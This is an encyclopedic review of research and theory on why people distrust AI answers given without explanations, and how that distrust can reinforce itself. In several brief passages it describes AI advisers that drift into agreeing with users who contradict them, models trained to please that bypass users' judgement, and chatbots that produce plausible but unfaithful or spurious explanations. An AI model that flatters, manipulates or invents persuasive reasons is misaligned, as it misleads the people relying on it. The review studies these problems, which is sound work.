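# Distrust of unexplained AI answers: causes, feedback loops and evidence

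## What an unexplained AI answer is, and how trust in it is measured

Distrust of unexplained AI answers is people's reluctance to believe or act on an AI system's conclusion or recommendation when it comes without reasons, evidence or sources. Such an output is a bare answer. The subject belongs partly to the psychology of advice-taking and partly to explainable AI, the branch of computer science that tries to make AI outputs understandable to people. Interest in the subject goes back to the medical advice programs of the 1970s.

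Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, recounts an exchange from the spring of 1979, when he had medical students and fellows try out the Digitalis Advisor. The program recommended doses of digitalis, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat but is poisonous in excess. One of them asked why the dose should be reduced temporarily, which the program had not explained. Swartout answered that the patient had surgery coming up, and that even surgery not involving the heart can make a patient more sensitive to digitalis. His explanation did not change the recommendation, but it allowed the questioner to check whether an operation was due or dispute the pharmacology.

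A conjecture about modern AI advisers joins exchanges like this one into a cycle:

1. Users receive bare answers.
2. They trust those answers less than they would trust the same answers with reasons.
3. They reject the advice, or challenge it.
4. The adviser's behaviour changes, either within the conversation or later, when developers train a new version on users' reactions.
5. The change moves users' trust again, up or down.

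The cycle is a reinforcing loop if the change lowers trust further or keeps it low, and a damping loop if the change restores trust. An adviser that users keep asking "why?" may start to give good reasons, which could restore trust, whereas one that users keep contradicting may start to agree with them, which gives them more reason for distrust than before once they notice. No study appears to have followed all five links with the same users and system. The evidence covers links individually, and a strong result for one does not establish the others.

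### Two meanings of "explanation"

The Digitalis Advisor had instructions for adjusting a dose, but it didn't contain the medical knowledge that justified them. That knowledge stayed with the people who wrote the instructions. Swartout compares this to a cook who can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. A program could therefore describe each step it had taken but not justify any of them.

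MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised physicians on infections and antibiotics, had this problem. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) cites MYCIN's rule that if a patient has an infection and lives in California's San Joaquin Valley, the infection may be fungal. A physician who asked MYCIN for its reasons could see, in English, the rule it had actually applied. But the rule doesn't explain why living in the valley would make a fungal infection more likely.

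Today's large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) tend to give plenty of support for their answers, but nobody can be sure that it describes how the model reached them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses "explanation" to mean the supporting details that come with an answer, whether or not those details reflect the model's actual workings. An unexplained answer, in this sense, is one that comes without supporting details.

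An explanation in the other sense is called *faithful*, meaning that it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg stress this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They give the example of a separate text generator that learns from written explanations and then produces more of them for another model's decisions. Its explanations may read well, but nothing ties them to what the other model did.

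Whether an explanation is true is separate from whether it is persuasive or faithful to the program. Suppose the Digitalis Advisor had printed, beneath its recommendation, that the patient's potassium was high and that high potassium makes digitalis more dangerous. Many laymen would accept that explanation, but it is false (Swartout lists *low* potassium among the risk factors). It is also unfaithful, since the program had lowered the dose because of the surgery. The recommendation would still be sound. An explanation's persuasiveness depends on the reader and the prose, and a fluent writer, human or machine, can be persuasive without knowing either the pharmacology or the program.

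LLMs' explanations of their own answers give particular grounds for suspicion. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to information about that process. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) concludes that a model's written reasoning does not always cause the answer it accompanies. It cites a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to the input and found that these could sway the written reasoning.

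A chatbot's explanations probably still carry some information about how it decides, though a user cannot tell from the text how much. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a test in which one model had to predict another's behaviour, with and without the other's explanations. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best-performing models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a model edits an input in a way meant to change its own answer, and the experimenters check whether the answer changes. Each doubling of model size went with a 12-point rise in the success rate. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports no clear trend with size among proprietary models, and *From Plausible to Actionable* rejects the existing tests as unsuited to explanations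 a model gives of itself. All such figures rest on proxies because nobody can observe the decision process directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that the results can vary with the task and the model.

How much an explanation's faithfulness to the model's reasoning matters depends on what the user wants. Someone deciding whether to take a drug needs the stated reason to be true, but may not care whether the model used it. Someone refused a loan by a bank's model needs to know what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when faithfulness has legal consequences.

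### Trust, reliance and the two ways of getting it wrong

In *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (explainable AI), Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) use Lee and See's definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Since an attitude is not visible, researchers measure it by questionnaire. One widely used scale has twelve items, and researchers treat the combined score as the person's level of trust. Reliance is behaviour, so researchers measure it by observing what people do with the advice.

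People's behavior toward an AI is easily confused with their attitude toward it. Scharowski and colleagues describe two studies that both reported on "trust". In one, Lai and Tan counted how often people followed a machine's verdict on whether a hotel review was genuine. In the other, Cheng and colleagues surveyed people about an algorithm for university admissions. A claim that explanations raise trust, or fail to, can therefore refer to either behavior or attitude.

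How much people say they trust an AI doesn't always match how much they rely on it. A user may trust an AI a good deal but overrule it because she trusts herself more, or follow advice she would rate poorly because she is in a hurry. Scharowski and colleagues cite experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. So if questionnaire scores fell after people received unexplained answers, that alone would not show that anyone had started rejecting the advice.

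In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) follow research on trust between people and break trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. A user may therefore doubt an unexplained answer because the system seems incompetent or because someone seems to be hiding something. They also argue that distrust is a separate dimension from trust. A person with low trust doesn't expect to benefit, while a person who distrusts expects harm and becomes vigilant. Someone can have high trust and high distrust at once ("trust but verify"). Visser and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical work behind this two-dimensional view, but it bears on the conjecture because a user who asks "why?" may be about to stop using the system or may just be a careful regular user.

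Some philosophers argue that people can rely on a machine but not trust it, because a machine cannot betray anyone. Scharowski and colleagues report one reply, that "trust" is the right word when people attribute intent to the AI. People are more likely to do so with a chatbot that converses in the first person than with a dose calculator.

Ideally, a user relies on an AI's advice when it is right and not when it is wrong, rather than having high or low trust overall. Rejecting right advice is under-reliance, and accepting wrong advice is over-reliance. (Visser and colleagues call these "disuse" and "overtrust".) Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user who rejects 20 of the 80 right answers and accepts 10 of the 20 wrong ones has an under-reliance of 25% and an over-reliance of 50%.

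Out of 100 answers, 80 of them right, she rejected 20 correct ones and caught only half of the 20 errors. Since rejecting a yes-or-no answer commits her to the opposite one, she ends with 70 correct, whereas accepting everything would have given her 80. Her reliance still seems fairly well calibrated, if a little cautious, when only the totals are compared, because she accepted 70 answers and the system was right on 80.

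If something such as a confident paragraph under each answer raised her acceptance rate to 90% for right and wrong answers alike, she would accept 72 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones. Her under-reliance would fall to 10% and her over-reliance would rise to 90%. Her score would rise to 74, even though she would no longer be distinguishing good advice from bad. To judge whether an increase in reliance from explanations is good or bad, one therefore needs to know how often the AI was right and on which answers reliance increased.

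### Weight of advice

Many questions have a number for an answer, and there people can move part of the way towards the advice. Psychologists study this with the judge-adviser experiment. The participant, or judge, first makes an estimate alone, for instance of a price. The judge then sees the adviser's estimate and gives a final one. The usual measure is the weight of advice, which Scharowski and colleagues trace to work by Harvey and Fischer in 1997:

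weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If a judge first estimates 100, receives advice of 140 and then settles on 110, the judge has moved 10 of a possible 40, so the weight is 0.25. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it scores 1. To measure the effect of an explanation, an experimenter can give one group only the figure 140, give another group the same figure with an explanation, and compare the average weights.

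The measure is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, negative when the judge moves away from the advice, and greater than 1 when the judge overshoots it. An average of 0.5 may come from a group in which everyone moved halfway to the advice, or from one in which half adopted it fully and half kept their initial estimates. The weight also does not show whether the judge should have relied on the advice more or less. In the example, the judge relied on it too little if the true value was 140, and should not have moved if it was 100. The method also requires judges to have an initial opinion, and many people consult a chatbot because they do not have one.

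Acceptance rates and weight of advice don't show whether a user challenged an answer before deciding. Kim and colleagues therefore also recorded how likely participants were to ask a follow-up question, along with their confidence, clicks on sources and time taken.

### Persuasion and manipulation

The people who built the first AI explanations knew that explanations change minds. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter from the MYCIN project, lists persuasion, along with debugging and education, among the reasons for having a program explain its reasoning. MYCIN's builders meant honest persuasion. Physicians are morally and legally responsible for what they prescribe, so they have to understand the grounds for the program's advice well enough to take responsibility for acting on it.

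Rational persuasion openly gives people reasons and leaves the judgement to them. Manipulation influences people by hiding its aim or bypassing their judgement, and it can use true statements. For example, a shopping assistant may be right that the more expensive of two kettles boils faster. But if its operator earns a commission on that kettle and has tuned the recommendations accordingly, the operator is manipulating the customer. Mueller and colleagues give a medical example, in which users are assured that a system draws on the best physicians in the country. This may win users over without informing them about the system's strengths or limits.

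*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) concludes that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue, because an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was correct. That seems right as far as it goes, since explanations tuned only to be convincing work equally well for bad advice. An unexplained answer gives the user nothing to inspect, but it is not manipulative merely for lacking an explanation, because it does not present an invented reason as a real one.

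Manipulation does not require intent. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes "influence and manipulation" as malicious use, in which a person uses an AI against other people. But a model that developers have trained to please could bypass a user's judgement without anyone intending it, and the definition of manipulation covers that case too. In either case, concealment can keep trust high for as long as the manipulation works.

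### From MYCIN to conversational models

In the 1960s, according to Shortliffe and Clancey's *Anticipating the Second Decade*, researchers in medical computing tried to get machines to make accurate decisions, and in the 1970s they realised that physicians would also want those decisions justified. MYCIN's first explanation feature was a debugging command called RULE, which displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team saw that an English version would be useful to physicians, and later added WHY and HOW commands for tracing the reasoning. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, then asked 146 physicians to rate fifteen possible demands on such programs from −2 to +2. The ability to explain decisions came first, at 1.42, and never making an incorrect diagnosis came fourteenth, at −0.45. They concluded that physicians would reject a system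 that gave its advice dogmatically, however accurate it was. But 85 of the 146 had signed up for a course on medical computing, and the survey measured opinions about hypothetical programs rather than reliance on real ones. MYCIN itself faced practical obstacles, according to Mueller and colleagues: the wards had no terminals, staff had to enter the data by hand, and a consultation took twenty minutes. Research on explanation dwindled along with expert systems from the early 1990s (Mueller and colleagues call it the "Explainability Winter") and revived in the 2010s with deep neural networks, whose own developers often could not account for the outputs. Conversational models, as Kim and colleagues note, rarely give an answer alone, so users now mostly get explanations without asking for them. This is probably because people prefer longer responses and developers tune the models on people's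 preferences.

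## Theory: why a missing explanation can lower trust

Psychologists and economists had reasons to expect people to distrust unexplained answers long before chatbots existed. Their theories concern the second link of the cycle, the loss of trust when reasons are missing. Most of these theorists had human advisers in mind, such as fellow students, gossiping friends and salesmen, so it matters which of their assumptions also hold for an AI.

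### Egocentric discounting

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students to estimate the dates of fifteen historical events. He then showed them another student's estimate for each date and let them revise their own, with a small bonus for accuracy. The advice consisted only of a year and a letter that stood for the adviser. On average the students gave it a weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 gave it less weight than their own estimates. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting.

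One sample question was when the Suez Canal opened. If a student said 1905 and the adviser said 1830, a student who gave the advice as much weight as students did on average would move to 1885. The midpoint of the two estimates is 1867 or 1868, and the canal opened in 1869. Averaging isn't usually this accurate. But the advisers were also students and, on the whole, no worse at history than the people they advised, so the students would probably have been more accurate if they had given both estimates equal weight.

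Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, attribute discounting to people knowing their own reasons but not the adviser's. The student knows why she said 1905, perhaps because she remembers a photograph of steamships in the canal, but all she knows of the adviser's thinking is the answer, 1830. If people weigh opinions by the evidence they can recall for each, they will favour their own even if they are not vain. On this account, an explanation should make people give advice more weight, because it shows them the adviser's evidence.

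The account also implies that people with no opinion of their own have nothing to favour. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, tested this by asking students how many calories various foods contain. One group gave an estimate and then saw five other people's. The other group saw six people's estimates for a food identified only by a letter, such as "D", so they could not form an opinion of their own. Students who knew the food kept their first estimate 52.5% of the time, and their final answers were off by 76 calories on average. Those who did not know the food weighted the advice more evenly and were off by 66, though they felt less confident. The result was much the same in a second study where nobody had to state an initial estimate, so just knowing the food was enough to make people use the advice less well.

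Many people ask a chatbot because they have no idea of the answer, so they are in the same position as the student asked about "D". Egocentric discounting gives little reason to expect them to discount an unexplained answer. This bias should matter more for a physician who has already made a diagnosis, or a programmer who thinks she knows where the bug is.

Access to reasons can't fully explain why people discount advice, though. In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) asked people online for the life expectancy in eight countries, then reminded them of each answer and showed them someone else's. On one or two questions, the experimenters secretly switched the labels. The "advice" was now the participant's own earlier answer, while the answer attributed to the participant was an arbitrary number or one they had given for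 another country. Participants who recalled their real reasons should have found the advice more convincing. Yet among those who didn't notice the switch, the average weight of advice on these questions ranged from 0.22 to 0.39 across four experiments, so they leaned towards whichever number they believed was theirs. Hurrying participants, to leave them less time to make up reasons, did not weaken this preference.

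A quick guess at life expectancy in Brazil may not have many reasons behind it, so this is a poor test of considered opinions. The weights were also somewhat higher on the switched questions than on ordinary ones (0.16 to 0.23), so real reasons may have had some influence. Trouche and colleagues suspect that the repeated number simply seemed truer. They propose that people discount advice by default, because other people's interests differ from their own, and stop doing so when they trust the adviser or hear a good argument.

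### Epistemic vigilance

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argued that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. They compare this vigilance to walking down a crowded street. People don't much fear a collision, but they casually watch where others are going and look harder at anyone who seems aggressive or absent-minded. They think trust would be impossible without this kind of vigilance.

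A vigilant listener can check both the source of a claim and its content. A reliable source must be competent on the topic and benevolent towards the listener, and may be both on one occasion but not another. Joan, for example, may give good advice about Japanese prints except when she is selling one. To check the content, the listener can compare it with what she already believes. Suppose she believes Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells her that he is 22. Becoming a doctor takes many years, so the listener must either doubt Lucy or change her mind about Gil. If Lucy says nothing more, the outcome depends on whether the listener is surer of Lucy or of her own belief.

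A speaker can get past this obstacle by giving reasons. Sperber and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Paul Grice, in which Andy remarks that Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend these days. Barbara thinks he does. If she simply said so, Andy would probably disagree, so she says that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy may have noticed the visits himself, and if not, he will probably take her word for them, because they don't contradict anything he already believes. Once he accepts the visits, he can see for himself that a girlfriend would explain them, so he considers a conclusion that he would not have accepted on Barbara's authority.

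An AI's explanation can work the same way. A user who gets an answer without an explanation has to trust the system for the whole conclusion, whereas an explanation gives her the premises behind it, some of which she may already know or be able to look up. This should help most when the user has little trust in the system and a strong opinion of her own.

*Why do humans reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011) proposes that the function of reasoning is to devise and evaluate arguments intended to persuade. On this view, its main use is to let speakers convince wary listeners and let listeners be convinced only when they should be, not to improve a person's private beliefs. The theory predicts that people will be biased towards finding reasons for their own side, and Sperber and colleagues cite many experiments that show this bias. A listener should therefore expect the reasons she hears to be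 one-sided. She is protected by her ability to evaluate them, which she may lack in fields such as medicine or tax law.

People may be more wary of an unexplained answer about their own medication than of one about a stranger's trivia question, if they are less likely to accept a claim automatically when its being false would matter. Some philosophers and psychologists hold that people believe what they hear unless something makes them suspicious, which would mean that users mostly believe unexplained answers. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues taught people supposed Hopi words with sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. People whom the experimenters distracted during the signal tended to remember false sentences as true, as though belief came first and doubt took extra effort. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody had any reason to care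 what a Monishna was. When Hasson and colleagues ran a similar experiment with sentences that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

Discounting and vigilance both explain why users believe a bare answer less than an explained one. Neither implies that a bare answer makes users think worse of the adviser. If Barbara had merely asserted that Steve had a girlfriend, Andy would have doubted the claim, but he would have had no new reason to doubt Barbara. The cycle can lower trust from one exchange to the next only if the missing explanation also lowers the user's opinion of the adviser.

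### Disclosure and unravelling

Economists have a theory in which a missing explanation lowers trust. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, models a salesman who knows how good his product is and can withhold information but not fake it. In equilibrium, where nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour, buyers expect that anything he withholds is unfavourable. Sanford Grossman published a related model the same year.

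Suppose a product's quality is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, each equally likely, and the seller has a certificate that states the true quality and costs nothing to show. Buyers pay the average quality they expect. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would pay 3, and sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better to show their certificates. But once those sellers do so, buyers know that a silent seller has a 3 at most, and the price of a silent seller's product falls to 2. The process continues:

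| Qualities whose sellers stay silent | What buyers pay a silent seller | Sellers who would earn more by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

Economists call this unravelling, and it doesn't depend on starting from the top row. Whenever sellers of different quality stay silent, buyers pay them all a price based on their average quality, so the best of them can get a higher price by disclosing. Only the seller with the worst product has nothing to gain from disclosing, so buyers can assume that a silent seller has the worst product.

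The argument extends to advice if the best honest reasons for an answer take the place of the certificate. An adviser with strong reasons would give them, so a user who gets none infers that there were no good ones. This conclusion is much harsher than Andy's and depends on more assumptions, and the argument weakens when any of them fails.

One assumption is that the seller always has a certificate and that buyers know it. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose quality tests are sometimes inconclusive. A seller with a bad result can then stay silent and pass for one with no result. In the five-level example, suppose one seller in five has no certificate and cannot prove it. Sellers of quality 1 and 2 will both stay silent, because buyers will pay a silent seller about 2.08. Silence still lowers buyers' estimate of quality, since the average product is a 3, but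 they no longer assume the worst. Similarly, a user who knows that a dose calculator cannot explain its answers should infer less from a missing explanation than they would with a chatbot.

Explaining may also take money or time. If showing a certificate cost 1.2, a seller whose product is worth 2 would keep only 0.8 after proving it, so they would rather accept the 1 that buyers pay for the worst product. A chatbot can produce a paragraph for almost nothing, but the user still has to spend time reading it. A user who asks for the capital of Australia won't think less of the answer "Canberra" for lacking an explanation.

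Finally, the theory assumes that buyers think all this through, and people don't seem to do so fully. Jin, Luca and Martin reported in 2021 that people are less suspicious of silence than the theory predicts. If buyers in the example naively paid 2 to a silent seller, the seller with the worst product would profit by saying nothing. The theory probably overstates how much real users distrust an unexplained answer, and some may trust it too much.

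### How much to infer from a bare answer

How far trust should fall depends on how often good and bad advisers give explanations. The following numbers are invented for illustration. A user believes there is a 0.8 chance that an adviser is reliable. She also believes that reliable advisers explain 90% of their answers and unreliable ones 50%. The adviser then gives her a bare answer. Out of 100 such advisers, 80 would be reliable, and 8 of those would have left out the explanation. Of the 20 unreliable ones, 10 would have. So by Bayes' rule, which updates a belief according to how likely the evidence is under each possibility:

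P(reliable | bare answer) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

One bare answer has taken the user from fairly confident to doubtful. But the result changes completely if she believes something else about unreliable advisers:

| How often reliable advisers explain | How often unreliable advisers explain | Belief after a bare answer | Belief after an explained answer |
|---|---|---|---|
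| 90% | 50% | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 97% | 0.93 | 0.79 |

In the top row, a bare answer lowers her belief far more than an explanation raises it, because explanations are common and their absence is more surprising. The surprise grows as explaining becomes the norm. In the middle row, neither changes her belief. Most people have met an adviser like the one in the bottom row, though the row looks odd. A bluffer always has a reason ready, while a careful mechanic will sometimes say that he can't tell you exactly what is wrong with your car but doesn't like the sound of it.

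A missing explanation is therefore a sign of a bad answer only if bad answers are harder to explain. This is often plausible for a human expert under questioning, since inventing a reason that will satisfy a pharmacologist takes some knowledge of pharmacology. It is much less clear for language models, which can generate a fluent explanation for a wrong answer by the same process as for a right one. Unlike the certificate held by Milgrom's salesman, a chatbot's explanation can be false, and experiments have found that people can be convinced by explanations of wrong answers.

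A chatbot may give a bare answer because the company running it instructed it to be brief or because the user asked for one word. These causes have little to do with whether the answer is right, so the user is in the middle row and should keep believing what she believed before. If she loses trust in the chatbot over its bare answers, she may be applying a rule of thumb that works better on people. By the same reasoning, the mere presence of an explanation shouldn't raise her trust much. Explanations that resemble a certificate are an exception, because a quotation from a real document, or a calculation that comes out right when the user repeats it, is harder to supply for a false claim than for a true one.

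### Good advice that cannot be explained in time

Some correct advice comes without reasons because the adviser couldn't communicate them. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, present a formal model in which explanation can fail even when both parties are honest, rational and motivated to succeed. In their example, an engineer tries to explain a random forest, a system that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to a doctor. The doctor would quickly understand it as a way of collecting second opinions, but the engineer may not think of that comparison and may run out of time explaining the mathematics.

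In the model, the explainer's knowledge is a network of *N* linked concepts, and the listener shares *K* of them. The explainer offers one concept at a time until the listener recognises one, then builds a chain from it to the thing that needs explaining. Neither party knows beforehand which concepts they share. If every concept is linked to every other, the expected number of attempts is

*N* / (*K* + 1)

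If the explainer knows 300 concepts and shares 10 of them with the listener, this comes to about 27 attempts. If the explainer knows 3,000 and still shares only 10, it comes to about 273. Truong and colleagues conclude that the expertise that makes an adviser valuable also makes the advice harder to explain.

Each attempt takes time, so at some point it becomes rational to give up. Each failure is also evidence that the two have less in common than they hoped. If they start out thinking every amount of common ground is equally likely, a single failure lowers the chance that the next attempt will succeed from a half to about a third. People who are confident that they have common ground will persist longer, but even they may stop before finding it. The user then has a correct answer whose explanation she will never hear, and she must either reject it or take it on trust. Truong and colleagues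 recommend that developers earn that trust by building track records in particular fields, which is how calculators came to be trusted.

The model gives a good reason not to treat every unexplained answer as an admission of fault, but it makes explaining look harder than it usually is. Its explainer searches blindly, whereas a real one can ask what the listener knows or make a reasonable guess. The effect of expertise also depends on assuming that shared knowledge stays fixed as expertise grows. If the explainer knows 3,000 concepts and the listener shares 100 of them, the expected number of attempts is about 30, hardly more than before. A language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing presumably shares a lot of knowledge with almost anyone. On the other hand, the listener in the model is more patient than most people, because she accepts any chain of reasoning, however long,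 once it reaches something she knows.

Truong and colleagues also warn that language models can produce compelling but spurious explanations. A chatbot may therefore offer an explanation even when it has no real one, whereas the honest explainer in the theoretical model would give up and leave the answer unexplained.

### What the user must already know

An explanation has to improve the user's decisions if it is to deserve the trust it gains. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, ask how much it could improve them at best. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case as the AI (a patient's records and chest X-ray, for instance), knows how such data relate to the disease, and makes perfect use of everything. Writing *R* for this person's expected score, they prove that

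*R*(case data, AI's prediction, explanation) = *R*(case data, AI's prediction)

The explanation is computed from the data and the prediction, so it can't contain any information about the patient that they lack, and it adds nothing for an ideal physician who has both. Real physicians may miss what is in the X-ray until they read an explanation. Anyone who expects explanations to help is assuming that physicians sometimes miss things in this way.

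Guo and colleagues use hospital data to estimate the possible gain. A physician must decide whether to order an invasive biopsy. She scores 1 if the biopsy finds disease, 0 if it doesn't, and 0.5 if she doesn't order one. Using the data perfectly, rather than treating every patient alike, would raise her expected score by about 0.12, or roughly a quarter. An ideal physician who had only the explanation, without the data, would gain much less with any of the four explanation methods they tried. Explanations that showed similar past cases did better than those that marked the features behind the prediction, but even with the best of them the physician still had to read the X-ray.

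The theorem doesn't apply directly to most conversations with a chatbot, because the explanation often contains facts the user didn't have. But she then has to decide whether to believe those facts. If the chatbot explains right and wrong answers equally often and equally well, she can't tell from the explanation alone whether the answer is right. The explanation helps her only if she compares it with something she knows, or can find out, independently of the chatbot. This doesn't always take expertise. For example, the person questioning the Digitalis Advisor's dose only had to look at the operating schedule.

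Suppose, again for illustration, that an AI gets 80% of its yes-or-no answers right and always gives an explanation. A user who knows something about the subject finds fault with 60% of the explanations for wrong answers and, mistakenly, with 10% of those for right answers. An answer then has a 90% chance of being right if she finds no fault with its explanation, and a 40% chance if she does. If she accepts the answers whose explanations she finds no fault with and reverses the rest, she gets 84% right instead of 80%. A user who knows nothing about the subject, and is equally likely to object to right and wrong answers, still has an 80% chance of being right when she accepts an answer, however carefully she reads the explanation.

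## Theory: how distrust could reinforce itself

Distrust reinforces itself only if it changes something that keeps trust low or lowers it further. Otherwise, a user who doubts an answer may later learn that it was right and trust the adviser more next time. Distrust could change what the user learns about the adviser, how often other advisers explain themselves, how hard the adviser argues, or how developers train the next version.

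### Lost learning

People who stop following advice often stop finding out whether it was right. Suppose a visitor to a city asks an AI every evening where to eat, and it gives her the name of a restaurant and no reasons. (The numbers here are invented.) Its true reliability is 0.8, meaning that four recommendations in five lead to a good meal. She estimates 0.7, and she follows the advice only while her estimate is above 0.6, because that is how often she chooses well on her own. After each meal she moves her estimate 30% of the way towards 1 if the meal was good and towards 0 if it was bad:

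new estimate = old estimate + 0.3 × (outcome − old estimate)

One bad meal lowers her estimate from 0.7 to 0.49. She now chooses for herself and never eats at the places the AI names, so she has no reason to change her mind. Her estimate stays at 0.49, and she has one fewer good meal in every five.

A lucky start only delays this. With these numbers, she keeps following the AI after a bad meal only if she has had at least three good ones in a row just before it. About half of such visitors would give up within three meals, and the average would be about ten. All of them would give up eventually, since two bad meals in a row are always enough. A visitor who thought too highly of the AI would keep eating where it sent her and soon correct her estimate, but one who thought too little of it would stop following it and so have no experience to correct hers.

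Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect. The name refers to a cat that will not jump even on a cold stove, an image Fujikawa recalls in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*. Denrell and March were writing about risky and novel options in general, and wanted to show that people and organisations can look timid without having a timid character. The visitor is also acting reasonably, at every step, by avoiding what seems to be the worse option. Slovic's *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* similarly attributes distrust of risk managers to social and technological changes that systematically destroy trust, rather than to public ignorance or irrationality.

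Bare answers matter here because the user can judge them only by the outcome. If a friend eats at the recommended restaurant and reports a good meal, the visitor's estimate rises from 0.49 to 0.64 and she starts following the AI again. A reason she can check has the same effect. If the AI adds that a critic she reads has praised the place, she can look up the review and count the recommendation as good before eating there. An appetizing description of the fish might also persuade her to follow the AI again, but it would be just as persuasive if the restaurant were bad.

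Much depends on how far users move their estimates after good and bad news. Even with equal 30% steps, a bad meal lowers the visitor's estimate by 0.21, while a good one would have raised it by only 0.09, because she was expecting a good one. Many researchers have suspected a further asymmetry, in which people give bad news more weight whatever they expected. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports evidence from two surveys, about the nuclear power industry and the food supply, that people's existing trust matters as well as whether the news is good or bad. If the visitor moved only 15% of the way after good news, she would need two good reports from friends to come back instead of one. Slower learning can also protect her, since with steps of 10%, one bad meal would leave her estimate at 0.63 and she would still follow the advice. But Denrell and March point out that slow learners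 also stay longer with options that really are bad.

Unlike the visitor, a disappointed user might consult an AI less often without giving it up, since reliance is often a matter of degree (Lee and See 2004, *Trust in Automation*). Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias remains in this case. In his example, a learner tries something twice, then ten more times if the average result so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. The results come from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner's final average is below zero 58.7% of the time, and its expected value is −0.141. The bias arises because the extra tries dilute a good start more than a bad one. On average, ten further tries reduce a first average of +1 to about 0.17, while one further try moves a first average of −1 only to about −0.67.

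Denrell proves the same result for learners who use the visitor's updating rule and start with an unbiased estimate. Perfect Bayesian reasoners hold beliefs that are right on average, but in his model most of them still end up underestimating the option, while a minority overestimate it. The bias fades as the number of tries grows, so it should matter most for people who are new to an AI.

Distrust can also spread from one kind of answer to another. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* describes simulations and an experiment in which people developed a bias like the hot stove effect because they attended to only some features of what they were judging. A user who notices only whether an answer came with reasons might, after one bad restaurant recommendation without reasons, start ignoring unexplained answers about train times too, and never discover that those are reliable.

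This loop assumes that users see outcomes only when they follow the advice. That holds for restaurant recommendations but not for weather forecasts, because users see whether it rained even if they ignored the forecast. The loop would be refuted if users who saw every outcome avoided the AI for just as long as users who saw only the outcomes of advice they followed.

### Gao and Lee's closed loop

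Engineers had modelled much the same problem for people who supervise machines. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, describe an operator who can leave a plant under automatic control or take over by hand. Her belief *B* about the automation moves towards its true capability *C* whenever she can see how it performs:

*B*(n) = *B*(n−1) + [*C*(n−1) − *B*(n−1)] / *b*₁

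When she can't see it, her belief drifts back towards whatever she believed at the start:

*B*(n) = *B*(n−1) + [*B*(start) − *B*(n−1)] / *b*₀

The number *b*₁ is 1 for a perfectly clear display and larger for a murky one. A large *b*₀ means that she holds on to her latest belief and hardly drifts at all. Trust *T* follows belief with a lag, which *s* controls:

*T*(n) = (1 − *s*) × *T*(n−1) + *s* × *B*(n) + random noise

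Her confidence in her own control of the plant follows an equation of the same form. She takes over when her trust falls below her self-confidence by more than a threshold, and hands control back only when her trust exceeds her self-confidence by the same threshold. Between those points, she doesn't switch. Her choice determines what she sees next, which in turn affects her trust and self-confidence.

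Gao and Lee distinguish automation whose performance is always visible from automation whose performance people can see only by using it. Air traffic controllers can watch how well the radar is working even when they don't accept its information, but nobody can tell whether a photocopier's automatic sorter works without using it. In their simulation, operators abandoned both kinds of automation equally quickly when faults appeared, but returned more slowly to the kind they could judge only by using it. Gao and Lee suggest that this may explain why trust in an automatic pump controller did not fully recover in one earlier study, while people in other studies went back to repaired automation without delay.

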